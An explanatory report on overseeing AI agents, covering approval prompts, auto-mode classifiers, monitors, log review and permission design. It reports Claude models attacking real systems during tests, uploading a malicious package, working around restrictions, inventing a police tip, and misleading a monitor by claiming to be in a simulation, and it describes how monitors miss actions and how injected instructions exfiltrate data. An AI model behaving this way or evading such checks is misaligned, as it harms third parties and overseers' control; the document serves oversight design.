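Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* is the burden of asking. *L* includes only the loss that asking could still prevent. If a backup restores a deleted file in five minutes, *L* is five minutes' work, however valuable the file was.

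Suppose an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, so the average loss is $5 each time the agent takes it. A review that takes half a minute of a person's time at $60 an hour costs 50 cents, so it saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 17% saves an average of 85 cents per review before that cost, while one who catches 5% saves only 25 cents.

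Those two detection rates are roughly what the testers in Anthropic's experiment managed early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused the drop, unnecessary prompts make reviewers less likely to catch the risks in necessary ones. Suppose a session contains ten requests that carry these $5,000 risks and a hundred trivial ones. If the reviewer sees only the ten risky requests, they prevent an average of $8.50 in losses. If the reviewer sees every request and is tired by the time the risky ones come up, they prevent only $2.50. The hundred trivial prompts take time to answer and also reduce the losses prevented by $6, or 6 cents per prompt, which an assessment of each prompt on its own would miss.

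The same arithmetic applies to fuller prompts. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the short description cost about 27 cents of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, and the consequence screen cost about 55 cents. People caught 45% of dangerous requests with the short description and 76% with the consequence screen. If those rates held in practice, the extra 28 cents would be worth paying whenever the average loss from an action exceeded about 91 cents.

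Refusing a good action can also cost money. Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action refused about 6% of those the task required. If each wrong refusal cost $2 to sort out, that would add about 12 cents to the average cost of asking for approval.

The least reliable input is *p*, because a model released last month has no long record of failures, and an attacker can raise *p* by choosing when to act. Averages are also misleading when a loss would be ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million also averages $5, but a small firm might not survive the loss. The firm should make such an action impossible, or cap the damage, before it considers how carefully people read approval prompts.

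### Spacing checks through a long task

Even when nothing dangerous can happen, an early mistake in a long task can waste all the work that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that places checks to minimise the total time a task takes. They first watched eight people use real agents. The participants typically checked whether the result looked right, searched the steps for the first error, explained the correction, and waited while the agent redid the work. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

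In the model, the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*<sub>check</sub> + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D*<sub>*m*</sub> + *C*<sub>*m*</sub> + *R*<sub>*m*</sub> + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *D*, *C* and *R* are the times needed to find the error, explain the correction and redo the steps from *m* to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time from step *k* to the end. Since there is always a check after the last step, an algorithm can start there and work backwards to find the best next check for every point in the task.

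The shopping task in the experiment had eight steps. The agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it completed all eight correctly in only about 34% of runs. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. An extra check after step four cuts that to 80 seconds. If the error comes in step eight, the extra check saves no time.

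Forty-eight people tried both arrangements on simulated shopping, image editing and cooking-game tasks. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. People finished about 29% faster when the error came early and about 2% faster when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

This is good evidence for checking early in tasks that often go wrong, but weaker evidence for doing so with agents that rarely fail. If each step were right 99% of the time, the eight-step task would succeed in 92% of runs, and most extra checks would find no errors. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which also favoured extra checks.

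The model measures only time, so it counts a wrongly sent email as just the minutes needed to redo the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk as well, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes every step a user has verified is correct, which amounts to setting *d* to 1. But in the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

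### Approval tiers in products

Companies have mostly adopted a rougher version of the cost rule, sorting actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes such a scheme for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. Operator was meant to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and buying stocks. It asked for confirmation before making purchases, sending emails or deleting calendar events. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Operator could do most other things without asking.

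Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A person could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. The model is old, so the error rate means little today, but the distinction between easily reversed mistakes and the rest is still useful. Requiring approval before every action would have used much of the user's attention on mistakes that were easy to fix afterwards.

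Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI says confirmations reduce the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI may be assuming that people catch nearly every mistake once the agent asks. If people caught 60%, as Yan's participants did when they had to approve each action, confirmations would stop only about 55% of mistakes.

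A later agent, ChatGPT agent, asked for confirmation about as often. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it asked 91% of the time overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and at least 99.9% of the time before payments, changes to sharing permissions and high-stakes messages. In its current guidance for developers using GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still requires confirmation for purchases, destructive changes and sending data, which includes typing sensitive information into a form, even before anyone presses a button. OpenAI also warns that text on a web page can never grant permission.

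*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends three tiers for agents that its customers build. Reversible low-risk actions run freely, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier relies on the operator to step in when something goes wrong, so it helps only if the operator can act on the notice in time. Software outside the agent enforces the tiers, and an automatic filter removes requests that break the rules before a person sees them.

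AWS also plans for a reviewer who doesn't answer. After a set time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is usually not to pay. But if an agent is halfway through moving records between databases, stopping may be worse than finishing, so the designer has to choose the default for each kind of action.

Many people who build their own automations don't seem to include an approval step. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting apps and language models with little programming. Only 167 of them, or 2.8%, had a human gate between a model's output and an outside action such as sending a message. In another 1,592, or 26.5%, the output could reach an outside action with no check. In 2,509, it first passed through program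 logic, such as a filter or a condition. Among the templates where the study found a route from a model to an outside action, about 3.9% had a human gate.

These are templates, many of them probably tutorials, and a company that adapts one may add an approval step. The study also can't show how often anyone runs them. Some outside actions are harmless, such as saving a reply as a draft for a person to send. On the other hand, Tang and colleagues counted a template as having a human gate if even one route passed through a person, so its other routes may have no gate.

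In one template for processing invoices, a model extracts the vendor and amounts from scanned text. Ordinary code then looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. This saves a lot of human attention, but if the model misreads an amount and the result still looks consistent, nobody compares it with the original.

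### The case for deliberate friction

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that where the approval step sits matters less than what happens to the person doing the approving. Using agents wears down the judgement and skill that oversight requires, so if a firm adds a reviewer and changes nothing else, that reviewer will get worse at the job. They also warn of a possible feedback loop in which models trained on the approvals of tired people learn to win approval with confident, easily skimmed summaries.

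One proposal is for developers to slow reviewers down at important moments. A reviewer could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a short question about which assumption their approval depends on. Routine actions could be batched so that a person judges a complete piece of work. Employers would have people regularly do the job without AI and rotate them between tasks. Where possible, the reviewer would be someone who doesn't benefit from the output being approved. Many coding agents are designed without this separation, since the programmer who approves a command is usually the one who wants the work finished.

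Mitchell and her co-authors answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, but an agent asks permission partway through a plan it is already carrying out. They consider better tools necessary but not sufficient, because tools can't relieve a reviewer's fatigue or supply skills the reviewer never learned. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

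The argument about skill has some support from the experiment in which programmers who knew Python well found far more hidden defects than beginners. But the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that using agents makes anyone less skilled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that proposes the measures without testing them together. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

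Friction is also worth adding only if it prevents losses greater than its cost. Suppose writing down a decision first takes three minutes, or $3 of a reviewer's time. For an action with an average loss of $5, this step would have to raise detection from 17% to 77% to break even. For one with an average loss of $500, an increase of less than one percentage point would be enough. So friction belongs at a few serious decisions. If a firm adds it everywhere, staff will probably look for ways around it.

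### Approving the plan instead

Supporters of plan review can point out that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests they read the plans. Errors in a plan also do the most damage if found late, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest. One decision about a plan can replace dozens about single commands.

But an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The agent in the auditor example could have shown a perfect plan and still attached the raw rows, because the attack came after the planning stage.

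Plan review works better if the approved plan limits what the agent can do afterward. For example, approving a plan to send totals to one auditor could let the agent email only that address, and it would need the user's approval to email anyone else. This limit doesn't check the content of the message, so the user also has a reason to open the attachment before the agent sends it.

### A program at the gate, people for exceptions

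Anthropic would have a program review every action and ask a person when it can't decide. A program checks the five-hundredth command as carefully as the first. In one case at the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch. A distracted person could easily have seen the word "billing" and approved it.

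When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve a very small set of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so that a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The weakness of this arrangement is that people see only the exceptions the classifier recognises, so a dangerous command it misses runs without anyone being asked. The person who takes over after the classifier has blocked three actions as dangerous has to judge the agent, but may not have been following its work. Yan's participants blocked only 54% of unrequested actions even when a model had flagged all of them. The classifier may therefore provide most of the protection.

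In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The evidence it published comes from Claude Code. The other apps will take different actions, and many of their users may be less able than programmers to judge the exceptions.

### Removing the dangerous access

Willison agrees that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he notes that auto mode still lets some dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. His example is a software package with instructions to download some files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly sends all available data to an attacker. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this, since following a package's setup instructions is ordinary work. He would rather run agents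 without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Removing access protects the user even if nobody notices the attack. The malicious tool has little to steal if the agent can't reach any secrets. In the cost rule, removing access lowers *p* or *L* for every action, including those that never trigger an approval prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, starting with least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and ending with human oversight. The principles are ordered by stage, from design to operation, rather than by importance, so decisions about access come before there is anything for a person to oversee.

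Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful. An agent that can't read email can't answer it, and people will restore the access as soon as the restriction gets in their way. Even minimal access can also be enough for harm. In the auditor example, the agent needed the invoices to compute the totals and email to send them, and it leaked the rows using only that access.

A narrower tool would have helped, such as a form that holds six totals, goes only to the auditor and takes no attachments. The vendor's note might still have corrupted the totals, but the agent could not have emailed the raw rows as a file. A reviewer would have had only six numbers to check against the accounts.

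## What should watch the agent between approvals?

A form with six totals makes the last step of the auditor's report easy to check. Before that step, the agent may have read hundreds of files and run dozens of commands that nobody approved. A person could watch all of this, but then using an agent would save them little time, so a program usually does the watching.

A monitor can check each action before the scaffold carries it out, as auto mode's classifier does in Claude Code. It can also follow the run live and stop it when something looks wrong, or read the logs minutes or months afterwards.

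### How fast a monitor has to be

Like a person with a veto, a program that watches a run has to judge and stop an action before the damage is permanent. If it reads the log only at intervals, it adds a delay of its own:

*t*<sub>look</sub> + *t*<sub>judge</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

Here *t*<sub>look</sub> is the wait until the monitor next reads the log, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is again the time until the damage is permanent.

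Suppose the invoice firm's bank holds every payment for 30 minutes. A program reads the agent's log every ten minutes, takes one minute to judge it and texts the bookkeeper, who may need 25 minutes to see the message and cancel. In the worst case, this takes 36 minutes, and the bank has already sent the money. A more accurate program would not shorten this delay. If the program can cancel the payment itself, the worst case is about 11 minutes. The firm could also ask the bank to hold payments for an hour.

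A check before the action can't come too late, because the action doesn't start until the check is finished. Log review usually comes too late to stop the logged action, so it is useful for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

Damage can build up over time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fortune (2026) reports that the package was live for about an hour and that 15 systems installed it. A watcher that took ten minutes to respond would have been too late to stop the upload but might have prevented many of the installations. None of the affected organisations had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

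Anthropic then built a live monitor for its tests, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When this classifier detects a model trying to break out of a test environment or reaching the internet unexpectedly, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the run has already stopped by then, a slow reply wastes time but does no further harm.

### How auto mode's classifier decides

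Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a classifier check. Edits inside the project folder also go unchecked, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services. Auto mode also ignores any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the check.

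The classifier is itself a Claude model, and it works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also reverses some correct blocks.

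The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The scaffold removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't tell where the agent got a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job called abc123, the classifier can't see whether the agent looked that name up or guessed it. Its instructions are to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised.

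By default it has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or changing the agent's own permissions. A clear request from the user can override most of them, but not the ban on sending secrets out. Organisations can also add their own bans.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction not to work around the block. If the block was a mistake, the agent normally needs one more attempt. The classifier also checks the handover when the agent gives a task to a helper. The agent's instruction appears in the helper's context where the user's message would be, so anything in it would look as if a person had asked for it.

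### What the tests found

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the results on a separate set that Anthropic never saw are better evidence. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

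An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests written so that the user's wish was clear but its limits were easy to overstep. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names. A fixed rule determined which jobs each request covered. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 were unsafe, mostly because they affected things the user had not authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions.

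| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | 17% | about 6 |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | about 18 |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before the improvements | 12% | about 8 |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | about 14 |
| Ji and colleagues: all 142 unsafe actions | 81.0% | about 1.2 |
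| Ji and colleagues: the 91 that reached the classifier | 70.3% | about 1.4 |

The last two rows differ because 51 of the unsafe actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Version control makes edits to source code easy to reverse, but it is a weaker safeguard when the folder also holds files that control live systems.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They also ran the test in April 2026, before the improvements. Another Claude model graded the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its grades agreed with 44. Anthropic's figure is also uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

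Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses helps reconcile the two results. In most of those it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The requests in the independent test also made it hard to tell what the user had agreed to. The classifier seems good at detecting destructive commands but much worse at telling whose job or branch the user meant. In the independent test, it also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, and the share of requests that the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% with no checks to 32.8% with auto mode.

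The prompt injection results provide little evidence about how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded.

A check that reads only a command's text has the same problem human reviewers had with `npm test`, because the text may not reveal what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests giving the approver a short report of the command's effects in a sandbox. In one case, auto mode had allowed a database command that the user requested but that also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the approver to block the command. The agent then made a backup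 and ran only the part the user needed. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. But a sandbox can show only what happens inside it, so testing a command that acts on a remote service would require a realistic copy of that service.

### After three blocks in a row

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries. They aren't fully independent, since a blocked agent often tries something similar, but three in a row still suggests an unusual session. Either the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous, or the classifier judges that kind of task badly.

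The user has to work out which, starting from a question about the latest command and without the time Bainbridge's plant operators had to get a feel for the process before taking over. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so a growing number of users may see their first approval prompt at this point.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the attacks on real systems offers some evidence about how such a moment might arise. Anthropic replayed the records to test what auto mode would have done. After a block, Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Three blocks in a row would have come quickly, and Anthropic considers it unlikely that the attack could have continued without the user's knowledge. But a user who knows about a command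 can still approve it, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

The scaffold could help the user catch up by showing all three blocked actions beside the original request, with the reason for each block. In a run that lasts for days, the other limit, twenty blocks in a session, may trigger a handover only because the run is long. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 5,000 checked actions. If nobody is there to ask, Claude Code ends the process, even if the job is half done.

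### A false tip and a ten-week delay

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted it through a Philadelphia police website. It was running an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks for random web pages and perform them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, among other things, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

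Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in October. The police, who had marked the tip as spam and had not passed it on for investigation, called the delay unacceptable.

A live watcher could not have recalled the tip once the model had submitted the form. A check before submission or a test environment that blocked form submissions could have stopped it. Quick log review could also have helped: if Anthropic had read the log the next morning, it could have withdrawn the tip before a detective acted on it. After ten weeks, only luck and a spam filter had kept the police from wasting work on it.

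The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw, or reached data available only for a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. New tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested them, but this is weak evidence that they would block the next one, because Anthropic already knew what these cases looked like.

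Reviewing logs is also hard at this scale. Anthropic first looked for attacks like the one with the malicious package in about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, until it turned up more transcripts in August. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

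Even a search like that covers only agents whose work somebody records. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an investigation summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR judged it plausible that agents working within these companies could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

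A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers relevant to chemical and biological weapons. If a company tested its monitor every week with a harmless example it should flag, as industrial plants test their shutdown valves, a complete failure would go unnoticed for about a week at most.

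### Should the monitor read the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning may reveal a bad plan to a monitor before any action does, but the replayed incidents show that it can also mislead. Besides auto mode, Anthropic tested an offline monitor, a Claude model that reads finished transcripts, including the reasoning.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor did |
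|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When the monitor could see this reasoning, it treated the attack as a permitted exercise. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

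Some people at Anthropic had made much the same mistake. In July the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

The research model's case is a good argument against simply withholding the model's reasoning from the monitor. The model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results. Only the model's written remark that it had harmed a real system revealed the incident. It would be sensible to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but they are easier to tolerate in a log review than in a check that interrupts work.

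A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on that reasoning staying candid. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while acting as before. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". Developers who want to use the reasoning as a warning sign have a strong reason not to grade it, even when they dislike what it contains.

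### How independent is a monitor of the same family?

The agents and monitors in these tests were nearly all Claude models. In the study by Ji and colleagues, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's description of auto mode from around that time says the classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6. If a model tends to read "my stale job" too broadly when it acts, it may read the phrase just as broadly when it checks the action. The 70.3% miss rate fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the requests would be hard for any monitor. The study didn't test a different monitor.

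The experiment with the agent's reasoning removed shows that the same monitor can become more independent when it no longer relies on the agent's account of the situation. But removing text can't remove habits that both models acquired in training.

A direct test would be to give monitors from different developers the same set of dangerous actions and count the misses they share. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%, for a risk reduction factor of 100. If they share half of their misses, both miss 5%, and the factor is 20. A second monitor from the same model family might add even less.

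Like a plant's shutdown system, a monitor also needs to be unaffected by faults in what it guards. An agent's monitor should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't change. Limits that don't use a model, such as the bank's daily cap on the invoice firm's payments, avoid the problem of shared habits.

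## How can a person oversee agents that start their own work and run in parallel?

If an emailed invoice starts the firm's agent at three in the morning, the bank's cap still works, but the bookkeeper is asleep and can't answer an approval prompt. A supervisor is also unlikely to have time to approve each action if the firm runs ten agents.

When an agent starts its own work, the useful human decisions come before it runs. A person can decide what may trigger it, what it may do without being asked, what it may write to memory, and when each standing permission expires.

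### What may wake the agent

If any email can start an agent, an attacker can start it by sending one. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes tasks that start when a message reaches a connected Gmail account, and users can limit these to certain senders or subjects. If the invoice firm limited the task to emails from its 40 suppliers, a stranger's forged bill would not start the agent and would stay in the inbox until a person found it. Filtering by subject is weaker because the attacker chooses the subject line. Neither filter helps if a criminal has taken over a supplier's account.

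The drawback is that the agent will miss some work it should do. A new supplier's first invoice won't trigger it either, so someone has to check the ignored mail now and then.

The firm also needs to limit how often the agent runs. Suppose the agent answers a supplier whose mailbox sends an automatic reply. The reply triggers another run, the agent answers again, and the loop continues all night. A cap of five runs an hour for each sender would end this, but it would also delay a supplier who sent six real invoices in an hour.

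None of this helps much if the agent can create new triggers. The *OpenClaw security checklist* from Zenity, a security vendor, recommends an alert whenever an agent adds an integration or a listener (a program that waits for incoming messages). Users should also find out in advance how to stop a run in progress. Pausing one of the Gmail tasks keeps it from processing new emails but may not end a run that has already started.

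### What it may do unasked

When agents start work that nobody asked for, a common rule is that they may read but not change anything until a person agrees. Dots follow this rule in their background research. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a similar choice for connected apps. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making changes, while under "Always ask" it also needs permission to read.

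This is a good rule. It would have saved Yue's email and kept the invented tip from reaching the Philadelphia police, because submitting a form goes beyond reading. But the agent finishes very little overnight, and the user starts the day with many proposals to review.

The read-only rule doesn't stop what an agent reads from shaping what it does later. Suppose the invoice agent reads an email one night, apparently from a supplier, announcing a new bank account. It can't pay anyone or change the supplier's record. On Friday the bookkeeper asks it to pay that supplier, and because the email is still in its context, it fills in the new account number. The agent has followed the rule all week, but the payment it prepared would go to a thief. The bookkeeper can refuse the payment, but the agent's explanation for the new number comes from the same forged email.

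The scaffold can weaken this link by starting the payment in a fresh context that holds only the bookkeeper's request and the firm's approved supplier list. The agent then also loses the useful information it found overnight and has to look some of it up again.

Reading can also leak information directly. A tool that only fetches web pages can still send data out in the addresses it requests. If hidden instructions lead the agent to open a page whose address ends in a customer's account number, the site's owner receives that number. So a read-only agent still needs a limit on which sites it can reach.

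### What it may write to memory

A background run that can write to memory isn't fully read-only, because a later run with more authority may act on what it saved. Starting the later run with a fresh context doesn't prevent this if the agent has saved the new account number in its notes.

Zenity recommends restricting who and what can change an agent's memory and configuration, and monitoring the changes. It rates the danger as high because one such change can give an attacker lasting control after a single incident, although the attacker must first gain some access. To limit changes to memory, the scaffold could let runs that no one requested write only to a file of draft notes, each with its source and date, and keep the drafts out of later runs until the bookkeeper accepts them.

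This creates another approval queue, and somebody who accepts fifty notes at once probably won't read them all. It makes sense to require approval only for notes that would change whom the agent pays, contacts or obeys. A model can misjudge which notes those are, so the firm would do better to keep bank account numbers out of the notes and in a supplier database that the agent can't edit. Passwords don't belong in the notes either. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group, warns that agents' memory files often contain access tokens, which work much like passwords, in readable storage.

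### When a standing permission expires

When a person approves an agent only at setup, they are judging what it can do at that time. NHI Mgmt Group points out that this approval stops being adequate when the agent later gains new abilities, apps or data. In ChatGPT, users can set a default permission for their whole account before they connect a particular app. Someone who allows read actions when only a calendar is connected may have forgotten that choice by the time they connect a payroll system.

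A permission could therefore lapse after 30 days, or as soon as the agent gains a new app. NHI Mgmt Group would go further and replace standing credentials with access that lasts only as long as the task.

Permissions that expire have to be renewed, though. An agent with 20 permissions that lapse monthly will send 240 renewal requests a year, and users may approve them as readily as they approve other prompts. A permission could also lapse overnight, partway through a payroll run, when the user is asleep and can't renew it. Few people will miss unused permissions, so those can be left to lapse. For the others, the renewal request could list what the agent did with the permission last month, so that the user has a basis for deciding.

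### Remembered limits and enforced limits

Each of these controls can be an instruction in the agent's context or a check in the scaffold's code. An instruction such as "never pay a new account" works only if it survives compaction and reaches any helper that makes payments, and if the model recognises the account as new and obeys. An attacker can also plant text that gives a convincing reason for an exception.

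Suppose the sentence stating the rule works 99.9% of the time. A bookkeeper who relied on it once a week would wait about 19 years, on average, for it to fail. An agent that relies on it 20 times a day would break the rule about seven times a year, perhaps with nobody watching. If the bank refuses payments to accounts outside an approved list, it will block such a payment even when the model forgets or misreads the rule.

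The agent must not be able to change the code that enforces its limits. OpenClaw argues that most scaffolds don't meet this requirement because one process holds the agent loop, the credentials and the command shell, and running that process in a virtual machine still leaves all three inside one boundary. OpenClaw separates a trusted gateway from the part that runs the agent's commands. Its policy code also "fails closed", so an action doesn't go ahead if the check itself breaks. OpenClaw is promoting its own product, but the argument is sound because an agent that holds credentials can use them regardless of its instructions.

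OpenAI runs its internal persistent agents with a combination of trusted control services, a sandbox, automatic review and separate agent identities. When an agent has its own identity, a firm can tell from the log whether the agent or its bookkeeper made a payment, and can lock out one without the other.

An application may also add agents or tools while it runs. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that the application's specification limit these changes too. One program would govern the changes, and another would check and record interactions between components. Their prototype demonstrates some of these mechanisms but doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

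OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before a dot acts. The protection a user gets from a custom rule depends on what applies it. If only the dot's own model reads the rule, the rule works only when that model retains and follows it. Having a second model check the rule adds another chance to catch a violation, and code that blocks the tool gives the strongest protection.

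However, code can enforce only what someone can state precisely. A ban on deleting email doesn't stop an agent from archiving the whole inbox, and no simple check can apply "don't bother this client while she's upset". Such instructions have to stay in the context, where the model can interpret them, but a limit whose failure would ruin the firm has to be enforced in code.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

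A person supervising several agents may not have time to answer all their questions, even if the questions are well chosen. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reports that users will soon be able to control several dots. Programmers already run several coding agents at once. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually opens three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to.

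Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its user gives it and stops at the first tree or rock. Its neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Fan-out is the number of such robots one person can operate:

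fan-out = *t*<sub>alone</sub> / *t*<sub>check</sub> + 1

where *t*<sub>alone</sub> is the neglect time and *t*<sub>check</sub> is the time it takes to deal with a robot that needs attention. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes five, one person can supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. After finishing with the first agent, the supervisor spends five minutes on each of the other four, and returns to the first just as its 20 minutes run out.

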